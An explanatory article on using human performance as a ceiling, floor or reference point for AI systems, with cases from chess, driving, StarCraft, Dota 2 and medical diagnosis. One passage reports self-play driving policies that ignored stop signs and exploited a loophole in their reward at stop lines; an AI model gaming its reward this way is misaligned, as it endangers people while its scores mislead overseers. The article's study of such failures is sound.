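# Human performance as ceiling, floor or reference point for AI systems

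## Three roles for human performance

People usually judge an AI system by comparing it with humans. Chess programs play grandmasters, diagnostic software reads the same scans as radiologists, and companies compare the crash records of self-driving cars with those of ordinary motorists. Researchers call the measured human result the human baseline. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe and oppose the field's convention of counting a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats that baseline.

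Developers may have goals other than outperforming people. They can use human performance as an upper limit, a minimum or a unit of measurement, and a system that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another.

Human performance is a *ceiling* when the system should match it and go no further, as with a practice partner at chess. The strongest chess programs beat every human player, which makes them poor practice partners for amateurs. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a program that aims to play at its opponent's level. Allie learned from 91 million games between people, and it also copies how long people think over a move and when they resign. In a study of 7,483 games with 2,412 players, its best version came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength on average. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess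 skill, beginners stand near 500 and top professionals near 3,000.

A *floor* is a minimum with no upper limit. Passengers in a driverless taxi want it to drive at least as well as a person, and few would object if it drove better. UN News (2026) reports that a UN regulation requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

A *reference point* is a level of human performance used to measure AI systems, without implying that they should reach it or stay below it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) mentions horsepower, the unit in which James Watt expressed the power of engines. The horse supplies a unit that buyers understand, without setting a minimum or maximum for an engine's power. Some accounts of AI progress use people in the same way. According to *Mapping AI Capabilities to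 Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, leading models passed average humans on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

### One car, three stages

Human performance can play different roles over the life of a single system, as its developers choose a target for training, then a comparison for testing, then a threshold for release.

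A driving system is built around a policy, which is a rule, usually learned, for choosing an action in each situation. The most direct way to get a policy is imitation learning, which trains the system to copy what people did. The developer feeds it recordings of human driving and adjusts it until it gives a high probability to the action the human driver took.

Copying human drivers has a built-in limit. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, points out that each recording shows only one of several sensible things the driver could have done, and that recordings contain few dangerous mistakes or recoveries from them. A car that drifts slightly off the human path soon meets situations it has no examples of, and its errors compound.

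The alternative is an outcome reward, a training signal that scores the result regardless of whether a person would have acted that way. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They combined this reward with self-play, in which the system learns alongside copies of itself. Because every car runs the same policy, the traffic becomes more skilled as the learner does. Self-play also lets the developer generate enormous amounts of experience, in this case the equivalent of about 63 years of driving.

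A reward of this kind leaves much unspecified. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a car rewarded only for safe arrival could learn to travel in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. This would be an alien policy, meaning one whose choices skilled people would rarely make and often cannot explain, however well it scores. Their self-play policy was less extreme but still odd. It rushed, swerved and drove through narrow gaps, finishing its trips in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for a version that the researchers kept close to human driving.

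A manufacturer might first train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers. Human driving is then the training target and, in practice, close to a ceiling, because copying gives the car no signal for driving better than the people it copies. The manufacturer might next add a reward for good outcomes to tune the car beyond its examples. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) reports an early attempt at this, using more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data. Adding simple rewards cut failures in the most challenging scenarios by over 38 per cent. In testing, the manufacturer measures how far the car's driving differs from people's, so human driving is a reference point. If the manufacturer then releases the car only if it crashes less than people do, human performance is a floor.

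The robotaxi company Waymo has followed a similar path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company long relied heavily on manual driving data and now also trains its software in simulation with rewards and penalties. A separate automated "Critic" looks for bad driving. Without one, the driving software risks "grading its own homework," according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo puts new versions on the road once it has used its safety framework to confirm that they pose no unreasonable risk.

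Waymo also publishes a comparison with human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, it reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The company calls these figures retrospective and judges readiness for release through a separate safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The average driver here is a reference point for a fleet already in service.

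Developers can leave human performance out of one stage and still use it in another. *DriveZero* describes a system that learned without copying any human trajectories, but still compares it with a human driver on a standard benchmark. The system scored 95.3 and the human scored 94.8.

### Better than people, or unlike them

A claim that a system has "passed human level" describes its results and leaves open whether it behaves as people do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between *human-level* and *human-like* systems. A human-level system matches or exceeds people's accuracy on a task. A human-like system resembles people in its pattern of answers, including its mistakes, its uncertainty and the way answers vary across a population.

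A person and a program can be equally accurate but make different decisions. If a doctor and a program each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, they may fail on the same ten patients and agree about everyone, or fail on separate patients and disagree about twenty. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, studied this problem in chess, where millions of recorded games let researchers compare a program with people move by move.

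Chess provides examples of three of the four possible combinations. At full strength, the program Stockfish is *better and unlike*. It plays far better than the best human players, and Zhang and colleagues describe the moves of such engines as inscrutable even to human experts.

Chess websites weaken Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it may search, so that amateurs have a chance, but this does not make it play more like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions and found that they chose the same move as the human player only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. The version that searched deepest predicted the moves of even fairly weak players best, although it played far better chess than they did. An engine that an amateur can beat because its search is limited is therefore *worse and unlike*.

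The same researchers built Maia, a family of networks trained on the games of online players rated between 1,100 and 1,900. The networks choose moves without searching ahead. Compared with a chess expert, Maia is *worse and alike*. The networks chose the same move as the human player in up to 53 per cent of positions, and each did best on players close to the level it was trained on. They also predicted people's blunders better than the other engines did.

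The clearest example of *better and alike* comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete and cooperate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) starts from a policy that imitates human players, then has the program look ahead for stronger moves while penalizing it for departing from that policy. At one penalty setting, the program predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy did and was significantly stronger. However, outperforming an imitation of human players is weaker evidence than beating the players themselves.

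Driving shows the same separation. Cornelisse and colleagues scored driving policies separately on safety and resemblance to human driving, using simulated scenes where the other road users followed recorded human paths. A policy trained purely by self-play caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of scenes and scored 0.680 for realism. When the researchers used 30 minutes of human driving data to keep the policy close to human behaviour, collisions fell to 0.7 per cent and realism rose to 0.725. A policy trained purely to imitate 52 days of human driving was the most realistic, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. Human drivers crash far less often than once in every sixty or so nine-second scenes, so the imitator drove much worse than humans despite resembling them most.

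Behaving differently from humans is not a sign of hidden skill, either. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies trained without human driving data for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu. The policies ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in their reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles giving way. They also scored below an earlier self-play system on standard benchmarks.

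### A worked case

A hypothetical driving system must decide at each junction whether to wait, creep forward or go. An error is a decision that forces someone else to brake hard. Per 1,000 decisions, the average person makes 10 errors, an attentive expert makes 4, and the system makes 5. In 120 of its 1,000 decisions, the system does something other than what people usually do at that junction. All these figures are exact by assumption.

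| Role of human performance | Standard | The system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, average person | At most 10 errors | 5 errors | Passes |
| Floor, attentive expert | At most 4 errors | 5 errors | Fails |
| Ceiling on behaviour | The usual human choice | 120 departures | Fails |
| Reference point | None | Half the average person's errors, a quarter more than the expert's | None |

The car and its record are the same in every row. The rows differ in the role human performance plays, and the floor rows also differ in the person chosen to represent humanity.

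Even if all five errors were among the 120 departures from the usual human choice, the other 115 departures did no harm. People err only about ten times in a thousand, so the usual human choice would also have been acceptable in most of those 115 cases. For example, a person would have waited for the next gap, while the car took an earlier one that was wide enough. A ceiling on behaviour rules out such decisions along with the bad ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how much it matters that the driver behind expected the car to wait.

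People behave differently from one another, so a workable ceiling must allow for that variation. If individual drivers depart from the usual choice in 15 per cent of cases, a car that departs from it in 12 per cent is within the human range. This variation can be large. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgement, the participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time on average.

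A ceiling can also apply to ability, as it does with Allie. The car would then exceed a ceiling set at the average person's level, because it makes too few errors, but stay below one set at the expert's.

### Why people choose one role or another

The arguments for a ceiling on behaviour are mostly about safety and predictability. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on self-play for driving, argues that policies that maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and be unable to coordinate safely with people. Ying and colleagues add that people can more easily understand a partner correctly if it reasons as they do, and can predict its actions with less effort. Some evidence suggests that skill alone does not make a system predictable or easy to work with. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate system made the human-AI team less effective because its users struggled to predict it.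 *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a program that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy but played the full seven-player game poorly with anyone other than itself.

A different argument for matching human responses applies to questions with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny or an act is permissible. Ying and colleagues hold that the proper standard for these questions is the spread of human judgements. They do not extend this to tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human mistakes could do harm.

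The case for treating human performance as a floor is that the benefit comes from exceeding it. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that such driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. Waymo says its cars have had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than average drivers would have had. A rule that limited the cars to average human performance would lose that benefit.

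The purpose of a human reference point is to make results comparable. Most people know roughly what other people can do but have little idea what a benchmark score means. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that human comparisons help policymakers and the public see which jobs AI could take over and what risks it brings. They propose grading each task by the share of the world's population that can do it, so that a system's level means the same thing across tests. Many existing comparisons use whoever was easiest to recruit, often graduate students, the researchers' collaborators or paid online workers. A system that looks superhuman compared with one of these groups may look ordinary compared with another.

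## Which people to compare with, and how to measure them

Researchers who measure a human baseline decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, what to pay them, how long to give them, which tools to allow and how to summarise the results. Any of these decisions can raise or lower the human score, and so make the same AI system look better or worse by comparison.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well AI researchers handle these decisions. They drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to write a framework for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then turned its recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented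 enough to measure how much models and people differ. According to Romero and colleagues, such reviews have found pervasive faults, including samples that are small or chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and unreported uncertainty in the results.

### Whom to recruit, and how many

The right comparison group depends on the claim being made about the system. Average adults are a sensible comparison for something most adults do, such as following written instructions. They are too easy to beat at reading X-rays, so the useful comparison there is with people who read them for a living. Regulators of automated driving face a similar choice between the average driver and a careful one. Comparison with the best performers is necessary only for a claim that a system outperforms all humans.

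Even a top professional can be the wrong comparison. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO 5–0 at StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands one of three races. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) points out that TLO was not playing his usual race. A week later AlphaStar beat another professional, MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) ranks MaNa among the ten strongest players of the race used in both matches, so the second result is much better evidence of how the program compares with the best humans.

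The number of people needed depends on what the researchers want to estimate. Suppose doctors' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 20 randomly chosen doctors will typically fall within about 2 points of the true average, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size (10/√20 ≈ 2.2). But there is only an 18 per cent chance that the 20 include anyone in the top 1 per cent of doctors (1 − 0.99²⁰). A small study can therefore give a fair estimate of the average while providing almost no information about the best doctors. Asking each doctor more questions gives more precise individual scores without making the group more representative.

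### Effort, time and tools

Pay affects how hard people try. Participants paid a flat fee per question make more money by hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care. Time limits also change what a test measures. The reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study, allows two minutes for 13 questions, so it measures speed as well as reasoning.

People may also stop trying when they expect to lose. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that their system, OpenAI Five, won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public at Dota 2, an online battle game between teams of five. They counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it, which happened in 3,140 of the system's 7,215 victories. Some teams left before the main game had begun. Excluding every abandoned game lowers the win rate only to 99.0 per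 cent, but in a closer contest, counting abandoned games as wins could change which side came out ahead.

Tools can greatly affect the human score. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) measured how often clinicians included the right diagnosis in a list of up to ten. They did so in 36.1 per cent of cases without the study's language model, 44.4 per cent with search tools and 51.7 per cent with the model. A system that scored 40 per cent would beat the first group but not the second.

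### Averages and distributions

An average score may not be close to any participant's score. If half the participants score 90 per cent and the other half score 50, the mean is 70. A system that scores 75 "beats humans" by this measure, although half the participants did better. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the whole distribution or the share of people the system outperforms. DeepMind later reported, for example, that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 active players on the game's European server.

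The human and AI scores should also be calculated in the same way. A model's best result from ten attempts is not comparable with the average person's result from one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to justify their choice if they summarise human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. It also asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison.

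Developers have only partly met such standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three contained several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues grade tasks by the share of the world's population that can do them. No one can give every benchmark to a random sample of humanity, so they estimate how such a sample would perform.

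The method starts with questions that people have already answered, taken from five sources that include international school tests, UK Biobank and a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Language models then estimate what share of the world's population would answer the question correctly, given the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share of them who got it right. For example, 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds in one international study could work out a man's walking speed from a formula. The language model must adjust this figure to account for groups such as adults who have forgotten their algebra and people who had little schooling.

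If *p* is the estimated share of the world's population that would succeed, the question's difficulty level is

L = −log_B(*p*)

where B sets the size of each step. With B = 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. The researchers estimate a separate B for each ability by comparing the rated levels with the estimated success rates, using only questions on which that ability was the greatest demand or tied for it.

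The researchers have no true worldwide results to check against, so they tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming the subgroup's rate applied to everyone gave an error of about 7 points.

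The method did worse on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, with errors of 12 to 16 points. The models' predictions correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the adjustment made the estimates worse on this measure. Extrapolating to all of humanity is also a much bigger step than extrapolating from a subgroup to a sample that already contains it. The main ICAR sample was mostly students, and about three-quarters of the participants lived in the United States.

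The estimated steps varied greatly between abilities. Each level up divides the share of people who succeed by B, which was about 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. Going up three levels therefore divides that share by about 4,900 for attention and 130 for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, B was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. For understanding other minds, questions seemed to get easier as their ratings rose, probably because there were few examples at the higher levels. Questions with the same rating on different abilities can therefore differ in difficulty. After recalibrating the scales, Romero and colleagues found that current AI stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

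The resulting scale works better as a reference point than as a floor. The world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so its average may be easier to exceed than the average for healthy, educated adults. For example, a hospital would learn little from the fact that a diagnostic system scores higher than most of the world's population on a test of medical knowledge.

### Doctors without their usual aids

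The choice of people and tools was central to a dispute over Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short case summary, then asks questions and orders medical tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only the findings they request.

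In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five members of a medical panel. One member keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, while another looks for evidence against the most likely one. In its most accurate configuration, the system diagnosed 85.5 per cent of cases correctly. The 21 doctors in the study averaged 19.9 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent.

All 21 doctors were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had removed textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of medical practice. They also thought that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions and that the cases were too unusual to represent ordinary medicine.

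Microsoft had acknowledged these limits and defended the restrictions. King and Nori (2025) write in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the aim was a "fair comparison to raw human performance." Nori and colleagues add that doctors could have found the published cases online, and that search engines might have shown them AI-generated answers.

Those are good reasons to block the open web, but a closed library of textbooks and guidelines would have given doctors some of their usual aids without revealing the answers. The restriction probably does not explain the whole gap, which was more than 60 percentage points. Search tools added about 8 points in the 2023 study of diagnostic lists, although that study used a different measure. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which 46 doctors with internet search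 and medical references still scored below a chatbot working alone.

The sample is large enough to show that generalists working alone found these cases very hard. The more serious problem is that generalists would normally refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues compared a simulated panel with doctors working alone, and they ask whether the proper comparison is an individual physician or a hospital-like team.

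Two other differences between the tests had smaller effects. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO spent $7,184 per case on simulated tests and visits, while the doctors spent $2,963. A cheaper version spent $2,396 and still reached 79.9 per cent accuracy. The doctors also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the system's main results cover all 304. AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases, so this mismatch more likely understated the system's lead than exaggerated it.

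The study is still limited by its unusual cases. None of the patients was healthy, so it could not measure how often the system would diagnose healthy people with a disease. More recent work is closer to ordinary practice. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases.

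### Speed and sight in video games

In Microsoft's study, people worked without aids they normally have. Critics complained that the AI systems playing StarCraft and Dota 2 had physical advantages over people.

DeepMind presented AlphaStar as slower than its human opponents. It averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

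Korzekwa showed that the averages were misleading because professionals issue many commands that barely affect the game. In one match, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, mostly by switching between groups of units early on without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked lower, at 495, but did so in battle, where its commands were precise and useful.

Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 matches between human professionals. The humans usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he could not confirm that any exceeded 400 to 450 without counting wasted or unrelated commands. Six times, AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds. He concluded that its speed was great enough to have substantially influenced the match. But he was not an expert player and judged by eye which actions belonged to combat.

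The other complaint was that AlphaStar received information about every visible unit at once, while a human sees one part of the map in detail and must move a camera to inspect the rest. DeepMind replied that the program shifted its attention between areas about as often as the professionals did, and that a new version that had to move a camera was almost as strong in internal tests. MaNa beat a prototype of that version, which had trained for only seven days.

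Five days after its announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than those of both players, and that TLO's keyboard habits had inflated his figure. DeepMind (2019) describes a later version with a camera and tighter limits on its actions, developed in collaboration with TLO. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the program could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, although its actions do not translate exactly into the game's own count. The program had a processing delay of about 110 milliseconds and also had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later.

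AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, under these limits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches and say that a professional player approved the conditions. TLO, whom DeepMind consulted on the limits, is also an author of the paper. In a simplified experiment, both tightening and loosening the action limit made the program weaker. The researchers suggest that faster agents may spend too much effort refining combat and too little learning varied strategies. The experiment is evidence that the later program's strength did not come from speed alone, but it does not show what decided the earlier matches.

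OpenAI faced similar complaints. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports co-founder Greg Brockman's estimate that OpenAI Five reacted in 82.5 milliseconds on average. OpenAI then slowed the bots' reactions to about 200 milliseconds, reported no visible change in their play, and attributed their strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. The Register (2018) judged that the bots still had an advantage because they took in the whole visible game at once, while people had to look around.

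The version of OpenAI Five that beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019 reacted in 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled experiments, and note that people are probably slower during a game. They also acknowledge that the program received all its information at once, whereas a human has to click to find some of it, but they do not believe this significantly biased the comparison. They gave the program data instead of images because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because rendering every frame would have multiplied the computing required.

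OpenAI's experience with the slower reaction time is useful evidence about reflexes, but it provides little evidence about the advantage of seeing everything at once. The match also used a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 playable characters. The result therefore shows that the system could beat champions at that version of the game, but it is weaker evidence that the system made better decisions than they did.

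Whether to impose human limits on a machine depends on what the comparison is for. Researchers who want to compare only decision-making should restrict the machine's speed and sight to human levels. A hospital choosing a system to read scans has no reason to slow it down to a radiologist's pace.

### The ceiling in the answer key

A comparison between people and machines can be misleading, even under equal conditions, if people supplied the answers used for scoring. Researchers often ask a human expert to label each case, then score a system by how often its answers match the labels. The labels include the expert's mistakes, so a system loses marks when it gets those cases right.

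Suppose a labeller answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. A system is correct 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the labeller's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The system therefore scores 86 per cent, which is lower than both its true accuracy and the labeller's. A perfect system would score 90 per cent, because it would disagree with every mistake in the key, while one that copied the labeller exactly would score 100 per cent.

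| Test-taker | Truly correct | Agrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the labeller | 90% | 100% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Colleague who shares half the labeller's mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| System with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| Colleague with independent errors | 90% | 82% |

The same distortion affects the human baseline. A colleague who is also right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agrees with the key in 82 per cent of cases. But people with the same training may make the same mistakes. If the colleague shares half of the labeller's errors, agreement rises to 90 per cent, and the colleague appears to outperform the system even though the system is right more often.

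The scored errors are misleading too. In 1,000 cases, the system and the key disagree 140 times. The system is wrong in 45 of these and the key is wrong in the other 95, so more than two-thirds of the system's apparent mistakes are correct answers.

If the labeller's accuracy is known and the errors really are independent, researchers can correct the score. With labeller accuracy *q* and system accuracy *s*, agreement is *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). Solving for *s* gives

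*s* = (agreement − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1)

In the example this is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, which recovers the true figure of 95 per cent. The correction fails when the errors overlap, and would give the copied labeller an accuracy of 112.5 per cent.

### Improving the answer key

One remedy is to use a panel. If three labellers are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Measured against the majority's labels, a perfect system would score 97.2 per cent, the 95 per cent system 92.5 and a copy of one panel member 91, so the ranking would again match their true accuracy. Panels help less when their members share mistakes. If a disease leaves no sign that any radiologist has learned to recognise, a larger panel will miss it too.

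In a version that takes less work, the panel reviews only the cases where the system and the original key disagree, without being told which answer came from which. In the example, reviewers would look at 140 cases instead of 1,000 and could find 95 mistakes in the key, but they would miss the five cases where the system and the key were both wrong.

An answer key based on later confirmation uses information that the test-taker did not have. For example, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious patch on a scan was cancer. Microsoft's test used this kind of key, because the published diagnosis came after the patient's full investigation. Deciding whether a differently worded diagnosis meant the same thing still involved human judgement. Nori and colleagues gave this job to a language model, o3, with a scoring guide written by physicians. The same model powered MAI-DxO, so there was a risk that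 the grader would share the mistakes of the system it was grading.

To check the automated judge, physicians independently graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors', where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They disagreed with the judge on only five diagnoses, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict, so there is little reason to think that the judge inflated the results.

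Doctors do not usually order biopsies for patients whose scans look normal, so an answer key based only on biopsies omits cancers that nobody suspected. Records of which patients became ill over the following years can fill some of the gap. Outcomes also provide the key in chess, where no expert has to judge who won, and some other tests avoid a human key.

Outcomes take time to arrive, and treatment can change them. If a system correctly warns of a heart attack and doctors prevent it, the patient's record will look the same as after a false alarm. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template for AI tests, asks evaluators to define what counts as correct and explain why their ground truth is valid. For a test of medical AI, that means reporting who or what confirmed each diagnosis, and what happened to the patients whose diagnoses nobody confirmed.

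## Training on human examples, on results, or on both

Developers can use human answers and later outcomes to train a system as well as to score it. They can train it to predict what people did, if they have records of those actions, or reward it for good results, if they can measure them. They can also combine the two by rewarding good results while penalising the system for straying from human behaviour.

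### Learning by prediction

Imitation learning starts from recorded pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to the person's action. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then adjusts the policy to lower its average loss. Language models learn from text in the same way, by predicting the next word or part of a word.

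The average loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match how often people choose each action. If 70 per cent of players castle in some position and 30 per cent push a pawn, the best predictor gives those moves the same probabilities, even if pushing the pawn loses the game, because the loss does not measure which move is better.

It also measures errors only in situations that people got themselves into, and so misses those that arise once a system drifts off the human path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere that no example covers, and it errs at every step from then on. A first error at step 1 then costs *T* mistakes, one at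 step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

which is never more than ε*T*². With one error per thousand steps, a policy that never recovers makes about 0.055 mistakes in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task. The task is ten times longer, but the policy makes almost ninety times as many mistakes. A policy that got back on track after each error would make 0.01 and 0.1.

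One remedy is to collect human advice in the situations the learner gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a method called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken, and the developer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats. The bound on the extra loss becomes *uT*ε, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length, *T*. If some mistakes can't be repaired, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the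 worst case, asking the expert for advice is no better than plain copying.

Plain copying can also do much better than the bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the logarithmic loss described above, longer tasks do not necessarily require more demonstrations. Their result requires the total reward for a task to stay within a fixed range and the learner to be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. It is strongest when the same policy applies at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

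Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to imitate because a copy can never match them exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. The proof covers smooth, simple policies. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can learners whose demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

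Recent work on language-model agents suggests that recovering from mistakes matters more than the length of the task. These agents usually copy a stronger model (the teacher) rather than a person, but their mistakes can compound in the same way. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software bugs. The teacher took some of the turns and labelled all of them. The models solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the problems in a standard test, about four percentage points more than with the best alternative method. Copying recordings of the teacher and training on outcomes alone both did worse.

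In an experiment in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the teacher took over late in a task, in the situations where the untrained student disagreed with it most. The teacher did better than the student from the same starting points in every environment, which should not have happened if compounding error were the whole problem. Konuk, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2026), in *PivotOPD*, traced failures to an early mistake and found that a few turns of guidance afterwards could often rescue the task. A policy that errs early may therefore fail because it never learned to recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, treats steady compounding as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. Long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

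### When copies play worse, and when they play better

Compounding error is one reason a model that imitates people may perform worse than they do. Another is that people think ahead, while the model learns only the moves their thinking produced. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that the strongest Maia chess network, trained on players rated 1,900 to 1,999, plays hundreds of Elo points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. In Go, programs that only imitated top players never got past the middle ranks of expert play on public servers.

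The weakest Maia networks, by contrast, seem to outplay the people they copied. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied this effect in *Transcendence* (2024). They use the term for a model outperforming every expert who produced its training data. They trained three networks on games from Lichess, a free chess website, capping the players' ratings at 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The networks received each game only as text containing the moves and the result, without the rules, so they had to infer which moves were legal.

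Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times to produce a legal move. The networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a network chooses its moves. The network assigns a probability to each possible move. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random according to those probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable move. Suppose half of all weak players find the right move in a position, while the other half are split among five different blunders. A network at temperature 1 blunders half the time, as the players do. Near 0 it almost always finds the right move, because no single blunder is as popular.

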